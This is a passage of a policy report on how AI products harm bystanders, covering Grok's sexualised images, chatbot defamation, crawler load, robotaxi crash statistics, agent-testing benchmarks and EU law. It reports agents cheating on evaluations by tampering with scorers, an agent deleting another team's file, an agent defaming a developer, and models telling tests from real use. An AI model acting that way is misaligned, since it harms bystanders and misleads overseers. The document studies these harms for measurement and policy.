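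About a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The technology site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the affair because it contained quotes that an AI tool had invented, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* notes that the quotes were attributed to Shambaugh, so a second AI product that he hadn't used misrepresented him within days of the first.

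### Sexual images and fraud

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results as public replies. xAI, which made Grok, also owned X.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. About 65% were lifelike sexualised pictures of people. Around 100 appeared to show children, which would mean about 23,000 across all the images posted. Sampling error would change the 65% by less than a percentage point, but it could change the estimate for children by about a fifth.

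A bigger problem is that the group didn't examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so its estimate includes an unknown number of images of people who don't exist or who had agreed to the picture. *The New York Times* separately estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Even if only a small fraction showed real people who hadn't consented, there would be tens of thousands of victims or more.

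Regulators acted faster than usual. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened formal investigations of X. The company first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers, which mainly meant that people had to pay to make abusive images. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes, but Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images of real people weeks later.

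Women whose pictures Grok altered in public replies could see which product had done it, but those whose pictures a user altered in private may never find out. xAI controlled the model, the chatbot's account and the network on which the images appeared, so it could easily have refused such requests from the start.

Fraudsters tend to hide the AI product they use. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received an email about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee stopped doubting it after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake of the finance chief or another colleague, and sent about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to the fraudsters. The employee learned that the call was fake only after checking with head office.

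Nobody has publicly identified the software behind the call, so it is hard to say what its developer could have done. Arup could have required a call back to a known number before any large payment. Companies can sometimes take simple precautions like this, unlike a pedestrian in front of a car, but it is harder for a grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson begging for bail money. Banks are better placed to help her because they can delay an unusual payment. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to reimburse individual customers up to £85,000 when they are tricked into sending money within the country. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to look for fraud even when nobody knows whether the voice was real.

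### False statements about named people

An AI product can also harm someone who doesn't use it by making false statements about that person to its users. Because someone usually has a screenshot of the statement, this harm is easier to document than the killings and stalking that plaintiffs have blamed on chatbots in lawsuits.

| Who complained | False statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, an Australian mayor | ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact helped expose it | Threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 and dropped the matter in 2024 |
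| Jeffery Battle, an American businessman | Microsoft's Bing mixed him up with a convicted terrorist | A court sent his case to private arbitration in 2024 |
| Mark Walters, an American radio host | ChatGPT said he stood accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group | Lost his suit against OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck, an American activist | Meta's chatbot said he had taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Meta settled in August 2025 |
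| Campact, a German campaign group | Grok said that taxpayers funded it | A Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota | Google's AI search summary said the state's attorney general was suing it | Sued Google in 2025, alleging that customers had cancelled contracts |

ChatGPT produced the accusation against Walters when a journalist asked it to summarise a real lawsuit. The journalist soon established that the accusation was false and didn't publish it. The Georgia court ruled against Walters because he couldn't point to any loss and hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. It also found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could make mistakes.

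The warning worked here, since the journalist checked. But it is uncomfortable that a notice shown only to a user can help defeat a claim by someone who never saw it. Wolf River's case is a better test of the danger, because its customers allegedly believed the summary and took their business elsewhere. If so, the company lost money because other people were misled.

The Hamburg court treated Grok's posts as xAI's own statements and issued an interim order within weeks. Such an order is easier to win than damages and more useful to many victims, who mainly want the product to stop repeating the falsehood.

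The developer can usually prevent such errors with the least effort, especially after the first complaint. OpenAI at one point stopped ChatGPT from producing Hood's name at all. This was crude, because it also removed other people called Brian Hood from ChatGPT's answers, but it shows that a developer can act without retraining the model. When nobody has complained yet, the better remedy is to make a chatbot check a source before it accuses a named person of a crime.

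If victims learn of the statement at all, they usually know that an AI product was responsible. Starbuck found out because a motorcycle dealer posted a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employer who reads something similar about a job applicant may reject the applicant without mentioning it.

### Small costs that add up

Companies that train AI models use crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Website owners have tolerated search-engine crawlers for decades because they bring visitors. AI crawlers bring fewer visitors and can be expensive to serve.

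In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. These programs accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps on servers near them. Automated programs also read obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres.

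In May 2024, a faulty crawler repeatedly downloaded the same files from Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software. The downloads totalled 73 terabytes and cost Read the Docs more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges. The crawler's operator could have prevented this with little effort by programming it to check whether a file had changed before downloading it again. Site owners can recognise a crawler that identifies itself, but others pose as ordinary browsers and spread their requests over thousands of addresses, so the owner may see only a surge of visitors and a larger bill.

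People who maintain free software face a similar problem with AI-written reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he estimated that about 20% of the security reports curl received that year were worthless AI output, and only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four people reviewed each report, often for half an hour each, so a false report could take around two hours of work, while its sender might have spent a minute on it. In January 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports, which removed the main reason to send bad ones but also meant that honest researchers were no longer paid.

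The trouble comes from careless bug reports, not from the use of AI itself. In September 2025, a researcher sent curl a long, carefully chosen list of possible bugs found with AI tools, and it led to around 50 fixes. Checking takes the least effort for senders, because they can test whether a supposed flaw exists before they report it. If they don't, the platforms that handle reports could ask new users for a deposit and return it when a report turns out to be honest.

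Matplotlib's rule that a human must understand each change follows the same reasoning, since it makes the person who used the AI responsible for checking its work. Shambaugh writes that low-quality submissions made with coding agents were already straining the maintainers before the attack on him. The volunteers can often recognise machine-written work by its style, but only after reading some of it.

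### People in front of the camera

Cameras in cars and glasses record people even when nothing has gone wrong and the user means no harm. A self-driving car has to film the street to avoid hitting anyone, so a ban on filming would make pedestrians less safe. The recordings can also help pedestrians later. In 2025 the Los Angeles police published footage from a Waymo robotaxi to help find a human driver who had hit a pedestrian and fled. But the robotaxi also recorded everyone else who walked past, without their consent, in footage that police could use as evidence.

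When a product records bystanders, the harm depends mostly on what happens to the recordings. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private clips from customers' cars with each other between 2019 and 2022, including one of a naked man approaching a vehicle. The man could see the car, but he could hardly have known that Tesla employees would watch him. Tesla could have prevented this harm by restricting access to the recordings and blurring people's faces and bodies.

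A security feature on parked Teslas filmed people who merely came near the cars. After the Dutch data protection authority investigated, Tesla changed the feature so that cars no longer filmed these people by default and flashed their headlights when recording. The authority held the cars' owners legally responsible for the filming, although only Tesla could change the default for every car at once.

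Smart glasses can be hard to spot. Meta's have a small light that shows when the camera is recording, but hobbyists have found ways to disable it. Even when the light works, a passer-by can't tell where the video will go. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, reported that contractors in Kenya who labelled video from the glasses to train Meta's AI had seen people undressing and using the toilet. Meta could have filtered out such scenes before any contractor saw them, and wearers could have taken the glasses off.

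A recording can also reveal a stranger's identity. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face-search website and a language model, and showed that they could find the names and home addresses of people they passed. The people they approached didn't know that software had identified them until the students told them. The students didn't release the software. The face-search company was best placed to prevent this kind of use, because it could refuse to search for anyone who hadn't consented.

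## Which harms to bystanders can be measured?

A driverless car that breaks a cyclist's leg usually leaves a police report, a hospital record and a video. Smart glasses that look up a passer-by's home address may leave nothing that she will ever see. To find out how often a product harms bystanders, and whether a safety standard is reducing that harm, a regulator would ideally have all of the following:

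1. An event that someone can count, such as an injury or a deleted file.
2. The *exposure*, meaning the amount of use against which to count the harms, such as miles driven or agent tasks run. Ten injuries in a million miles would be alarming, but ten in a billion would be excellent.
3. A baseline without AI, since human drivers also hit cyclists.
4. Attribution of each event to a product and to whoever ran it.
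5. A proxy test that predicts the harm, so that the regulator doesn't have to wait for people to get hurt.

A harm can fail all five tests and still be serious.

### Driverless cars and the people around them

Of the harms AI products cause to bystanders, crashes involving driverless cars come closest to being measurable. California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report crashes since 2014, and NHTSA has required reports nationally since 2021 under its Standing General Order. But companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

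*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports. However, the mix doesn't show how often each type of crash happens. If an unusually large share of a company's crashes involve pedestrians, its cars may be hitting pedestrians more often, or they may be better at avoiding other kinds of crashes.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes than human drivers, including crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

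Waymo now publishes results from the same method on its website for a much larger total, 271.3 million miles through June 2026:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Seven is a small count, and the usual confidence interval around it runs from about 3 to 14, which would put the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes somewhere between 85% and 97%. Chance therefore can't explain the gap, though an inaccurate baseline could.

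To build the baseline, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. They also adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, which raises the human figure by nearly half. This last adjustment is the easiest to question, since the 32% is a national estimate and reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% lower.

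Comparisons like this can also go wrong by mixing units. National statistics usually count crashes, while a company's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashed. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with national crashes per mile makes Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is. Waymo avoids this by counting vehicles on both sides of the comparison.

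The reported reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the reported reductions are 90% and 65%.

Independent researchers at IIHS reached a similar overall result. They started from the crash reports that all the companies had submitted from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco it had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, and in Austin it had 4% more, though the Austin sample was small.

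IIHS's president nevertheless concluded that the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The rules also keep changing. According to Waymo (2025), NHTSA dropped postcodes from the reports under an amended order that took effect after 16 June 2025. The agency restored them in September. Researchers need to know where a crash happened to choose a fair baseline.

Critics raise several other points:

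- The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and in cities with little snow. The results may not hold elsewhere.
- The average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Newer cars with modern safety features are a harder comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers overall.
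- A robotaxi often travels empty, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. This flatters the overall injury figures but not the figures for pedestrians.
- The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two other drivers swerve into each other, their injuries don't count. Nor do delays to an ambulance that a stationary robotaxi is blocking. Police records also leave out uninvolved-looking vehicles, so the comparison is fair, but both sides of it miss some harm to bystanders.

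Driverless cars do less well on the fifth test. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These findings are consistent with the results on the road, but to show that simulator scores predict injuries, researchers would need to compare several companies with different scores, and only one company publishes how many miles its cars drive.

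### How many miles would show that the cars kill fewer people?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without a death. If its true death rate per mile is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

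(1 − *p*)^*n*

Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below *p* per mile requires a record without deaths long enough that a fleet with a rate of *p* would have only a 5% chance of matching it. The distance required is about 3/*p* miles, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it.

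Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, and at its recent pace it would have passed the required 275 million in July. As recently as 2025, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* repeated the common view that so much driving was impractical. The required mileage also depends on the fatality rate for human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts that rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, and at 1.4 the requirement would be only 214 million miles.

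Reaching that mileage is enough only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human rate also includes blameless vehicles. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

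Assessing the risk to pedestrians takes an even longer driving record. The 7,522 pedestrians killed in 2022 amount to about 0.24 for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive nearly 1.3 billion miles without killing one to show that it was no worse. Estimating a death rate is harder than showing that it is below a given level. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the overall death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

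### What tests of agents count

Companies that host AI agents can count every task their agents run, but they seldom publish the number. There is also no human baseline, because nobody records how often human assistants email the wrong person or delete a colleague's file. Researchers therefore give agents staged tasks and watch what the agents do.

An early test of this kind, SafeLife (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), measured damage in a way that would suit bystanders well. It compared the state of a game world after the agent's run with the state it would have reached if the agent had done nothing. Later tests use more realistic software but mostly measure whether the agent acted unsafely. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 110 malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment, and scores whether they refuse and how much they complete. OS-Harm (Kuntz and colleagues,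 2025) has 150 tasks on a desktop computer, which cover misuse, hidden instructions from attackers and the agent's own bad behaviour. Many of the imagined victims in these tests are bystanders, but someone would still have to work out how many the agent would have hurt and how badly.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the broadest recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the worst result, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 4.1% within a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences in the ranking may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between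 the top and bottom models clearly isn't.

Cheating here means reaching a goal by a shortcut that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary, such as tampering with the program that scores the work. It usually harms the user, who gets bad work that looks good. But in one scenario Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team, a bystander, was still using. A benchmark for harm to bystanders would count the deleted file but not the tampered score.

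The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* makes a related distinction between cheating that could do harm in real use and cheating that only spoils a test result. An agent can also harm outsiders without cheating. The agent that sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police was carrying out the sort of task it had been told to invent. A price-checking agent that floods a shop's server with requests may be doing what its user wants.

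A low cheating score is mildly reassuring for bystanders, since an agent that respects boundaries is less likely to delete strangers' files. Nobody has yet shown how closely the score correlates with harm to bystanders. The 25 scenarios are not a random sample of the work people give to agents, so the 0.8% score does not estimate how often GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on everyday tasks.

Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on how carefully someone reads the logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) mentions two earlier audits of hacking-skill tests, one of which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis's own audit checked 1,518 runs individually and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs under the standard instructions. The tasks and models also differed, but a regulator who accepted a developer's count could be wrong by a factor of ten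 or more.

### A thousand clean runs

Suppose a developer tests an agent 1,000 times and it never harms an outsider. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning about miles also applies to runs. Under the short version, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3/*n* after *n* trials without a harm, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 runs that is 0.3%. If users then run the agent ten million times a day, it could be harming 30,000 people a day despite its perfect test record.

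| Clean test runs | Highest rate consistent with them | Harms a day at ten million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But the rule makes generous assumptions, including that testers notice every harm. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.6%. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed one of the four.

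The rule also assumes that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen's far less intelligent software could already detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test. Testing an agent a thousand times on one easy task also reveals much less than testing it on a thousand different tasks.

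For rare harms, the best evidence will come from monitoring real use after release, provided that someone looks for the harm and victims have a way to report it. An agent used ten million times a day reaches thirty million uses in three days. Running that many tests would be expensive, and making them realistic would be even harder.

### Tracing an agent to an account

A victim who can't tell whose agent did the damage can't report it to the right company. Chocron and colleagues propose two versions of a tracing method in which an investigator plants a signal for the agent to read and the company hosting the model looks for that signal in its logs.

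The simpler version uses an exact string, such as a made-up reference number. It works almost perfectly if the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. A plain text search found every planted string that reached the model. The main difficulty is getting the string to the model, because some agents have another program summarise a web page first. Strings in the visible text survived the summarising much better than strings in hidden parts of the page.

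An operator who wants to hide can have all incoming text reworded, which destroys the string. For such cases the investigator plants traits instead, such as an angry tone on a phone call or a particular page layout. Many innocent sessions will contain any one trait, so the investigator secretly picks several from a long list and the company looks for sessions that contain most of them. With five planted traits, the results were:

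| Setting | Sessions found, no evasion | After general rewording | After rewriting aimed at the listed traits | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The rate of mistaken matches, in the last column, matters as much as the other figures. If 10,000 agents were reading web pages during the period searched, a 10.6% error rate would put about 1,060 innocent accounts on the list with the guilty one. Stricter settings reduce these errors. If six of a conversation's nine traits must match, only 0.2% of unmarked sessions match by mistake, or 20 in 10,000, but the company finds only 79% of the marked ones. Investigators can check a list of 20 by hand, but a match alone would be poor grounds for closing an account.

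Evasion also has drawbacks for the operator. An operator could refuse every conversation that contains suspiciously many of the listed traits, but at those stricter settings it would abandon 84% of ordinary conversations, which might be more than a scammer is willing to lose. The hacking agent solved 46% of its challenges normally, but 9% when a filter looked for the planted strings and removed them.

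The evidence comes from laboratory tests. A language model wrote the conversations, and the error rate for hacking tasks is based on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

The agent has to read the signal, so an investigator who arrives after a single harmful act is too late unless the victim's website already contained one. The victim also may not know which company hosts the model and might have to ask several companies to search their logs. If the operator runs the model on their own machine, no outside company has logs to search. Even a correct match leads only to an account, which a criminal may have opened with a stolen card.

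### What people report

Public databases of AI incidents need no cooperation from developers, because anyone can submit a case. They work well for identifying kinds of harm, but they do not reliably show how common each kind is.

*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, gathered from sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and the technology forum Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports. About 41% involved no real damage, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Destructive actions appear in 17% of the reports, while unauthorised communication, which is more likely to involve outsiders, appears in 2%.

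The people who post on these sites are mostly programmers describing what happened to their own work, so their reports can't establish that agents rarely harm outsiders. Someone who received a strange email from an agent has no reason to post there and may not know that an agent sent it. The reports are also unverified.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller and more careful catalogue kept by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and METR scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it concealed. This criterion also excludes cases in which an agent harms a stranger by doing what its user asked. A developer that used either list to choose its tests would mostly be testing for harm to users.

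Neither list records exposure, meaning how much the agents are used. If reports double in a year while the use of agents triples, the average run has become safer, but the list will seem to show more danger. News coverage also distorts the numbers, because people start to recognise and report similar cases after a famous one.

### Images, false statements and fraud

Researchers can sometimes measure harm from a random sample instead of relying on complaints. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could do this for Grok's sexualised images because the chatbot posted its images publicly, the total number was known, and the account identified Grok as the source. None of this is true of images that people make privately with models they have downloaded.

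Testers can also use sampling to measure how often a chatbot makes false statements about people. They could ask it about a thousand randomly chosen people and check the answers for invented crimes. Developers could then compare the error rates of different models and versions before release. This test wouldn't measure how often real users ask such questions or believe the answers. Estimating that would require the developer's logs and information from the users themselves.

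Banks have recorded fraud losses since long before anyone could easily fake a voice, so there are events to count and a baseline to compare them with. But a bank's record of a fraudulent payment seldom shows whether the voice on the phone was real. Bengio and colleagues find that cases of AI-made content in scams, blackmail and intimate images are well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe they are remain limited.

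### When a user turns violent

Killings are easy to count, and police usually find out who committed them, but it is harder to find out whether a killing would have happened without a chatbot.

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users who kill at the world's average rate, which the United Nations put at about 5.8 per 100,000 people in 2021. They would kill about 58,000 people a year even if the chatbot had no influence on anyone. If it caused 50 additional killings, the total would rise by less than 0.1%. The total would vary by several hundred from year to year by chance alone, so comparing murder rates would not reveal the 50 additional deaths, even though they are plainly worth preventing.

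Reading a killer's conversations with a chatbot can reveal encouragement that no statistic would show. But it doesn't tell us what he would have done without that encouragement, since someone who is already becoming dangerous may talk to a chatbot about it, just as he might write about it in a diary.

Developers could measure an earlier step, the signs of psychosis or mania that appear in users' conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of either, or 560,000 people out of 800 million. A company could give a new version of its chatbot to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how often such signs appeared or got worse in each half. Because the halves were chosen at random, the comparison could show whether the new version caused the difference. It would be much harder to show that the new version reduced attacks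 on other people, because very few of those 560,000 people will ever hurt anybody. A developer could still have good reason to make its chatbot challenge delusions more often, even if it could never show that doing so had saved a particular life.

### Harm spread over everyone

When many small harms affect one organisation, it can often count them itself. Wikimedia knows how much bandwidth it uses, and curl's maintainers know how many false reports they read. Both can compare these figures with earlier ones, but they have more trouble tracing who sent the traffic or the reports.

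Researchers have no obvious place to measure a decline in the quality of public information. They can estimate how many web pages AI products generated, but that count doesn't measure quality, since an AI-generated page may be good. They also no longer have a world without AI to use for comparison.

Researchers can sometimes use a less affected group as a substitute for an unaffected one. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early chatbot was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

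The comparison is strong evidence that ChatGPT caused the fall in posting, but the resulting harm is harder to measure. The programmers who stopped posting presumably got their answers faster. The people harmed are those who would later have found those answers through a search engine, and nobody can identify them. Comparison groups like these will also become harder to find as chatbots spread.

### How each harm scores

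The grades below describe what outsiders can measure now. Several would improve if developers published how much people use their agents.

| Harm | Countable event | Known exposure | Baseline without AI | Attribution | Proxy test that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars injuring people outside | Yes | Yes for Waymo, no for its competitors | Yes | Yes | Partly: simulation, not yet checked across companies |
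| Driverless cars killing pedestrians | Yes | Yes for Waymo, but too few miles | Yes | Yes | Partly, as above |
| Agents and crawlers overloading websites | Yes, at the server | Partly: requests, but not agent runs | Yes, earlier traffic | Partly: many hide their identity | Partly: testers can measure request rates, but nobody has compared them with real overloads |
| Agents deleting outsiders' files or sending false messages | Partly: victims may not notice | No, only developers know | No | Partly, if a company hosts the model | Not yet: existing scores mostly measure cheating or misuse |
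| Sexual images of real people | Yes in public, no in private | Yes in public, no in private | Partly: older editing tools | Yes if a chatbot posts them, otherwise seldom | Partly: tests of whether the model refuses |
| False statements about named people | Partly, by sampling answers | No | No | Yes, with a screenshot | Partly: error rates, but not who believes them |
| Fraud with faked voices or video | Partly: losses, but not whether AI played a part | No | Yes | Seldom | No |
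| Violence by a chatbot's user | Yes | Partly: number of users | Yes, but far too noisy | The user yes, the chatbot's influence seldom | No: signs of delusion are countable, but their link to violence is unknown |
| Poorer public information | No, apart from local effects | No | Seldom | No | No |

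## Whom do today's AI laws protect?

Most AI laws protect users or people subject to AI decisions. In Europe, for example, a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software can ask the bank for an explanation, at least on paper. Scott Shambaugh had no similar right when a stranger's AI agent attacked him in a blog post. The few laws that protect bystanders deal mainly with sexual images and catastrophes, so they miss most of the harms that AI products have done to bystanders so far.

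The main laws stood as follows on 5 December 2026:

| Law | Who it mainly protects | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: chatbots must identify themselves as AI | Users | Since August 2026 |
| Companion-chatbot laws in New York and California | Users, especially those at risk of suicide | Since November 2025 and January 2026 |
| New York City's law on hiring software | Decision subjects | Since 2023 |
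| EU AI Act: rules for high-risk systems | Mostly decision subjects | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: ban on tools for sexual images | Bystanders | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Bystanders | Since May 2025, with a removal duty since May 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The public, from catastrophes | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, from catastrophes | From January 2027 |

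### A product-safety law for AI

The AI Act follows the model of EU rules for lifts, toys and medical devices. The maker identifies the product's dangers, reduces them, documents the results and declares that the product complies. National market surveillance authorities can later order a product off the market. The Act bans a few practices, and most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, and the rest are largely free of obligations.

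A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, or because its developer intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include hiring, education, policing and access to essential services such as credit. Most of these uses involve decisions about people. An agent that compares prices or writes code isn't on the list, although it can flood a stranger's server or delete a stranger's files.

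Kretschmer and colleagues criticised this approach in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2024), while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. They think AI has too many uses for regulators to work backwards from particular harms to precautions, as product-safety rules do. They would rely mainly on liability instead.

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. In July the European Union postponed the rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

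The same amendments moved machinery, which probably includes delivery robots, out of the Act's main rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Cars already had their own approval system. The AI products most likely to physically injure a bystander will therefore be regulated mostly under other laws. This is reasonable because the officials who enforce those laws know more about robots and cars.

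### The applicant and the stranger

Decision subjects get more protection from the Act than strangers do. Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they use it. According to RGPD's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe the kinds of people the system is likely to affect, and a careful deployer could include neighbours or passers-by. But a shop that uses an agent on its competitors' websites doesn't have to make this assessment. The duty is also among those postponed to December 2027.

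The right to an explanation is narrower still. It covers an "affected person subject to a decision" that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, and only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). A pedestrian knocked over by a robot isn't the subject of such a decision.

Neither provision covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. These are the listed systems most likely to harm large numbers of strangers. Excluding them from the right to an explanation makes some sense, because a family whose heating fails needs a repair more than an explanation. Excusing a public body from having to consider that family beforehand seems harder to justify.

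The amendments didn't postpone the right to an explanation, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply yet, and it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before they do.

The EU AI Act protects strangers better after a serious incident. Its definition of such an incident includes "the death of a person" and serious harm to health, property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The victim doesn't have to be a user, and the AI system may have caused the harm indirectly. The developer must tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (RGPD, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). Article 73 took effect in August 2026, but it too depends on the postponed definition of high-risk systems (EU Artificial Intelligence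 Act, *Article 73*). It also doesn't require anyone to tell the victim.

Any person or company can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The owner of a flooded website could do so, but would first need to know whose product was responsible and which rule it had broken. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the Act gives nobody a right to sue. Victims may have claims under other laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026.

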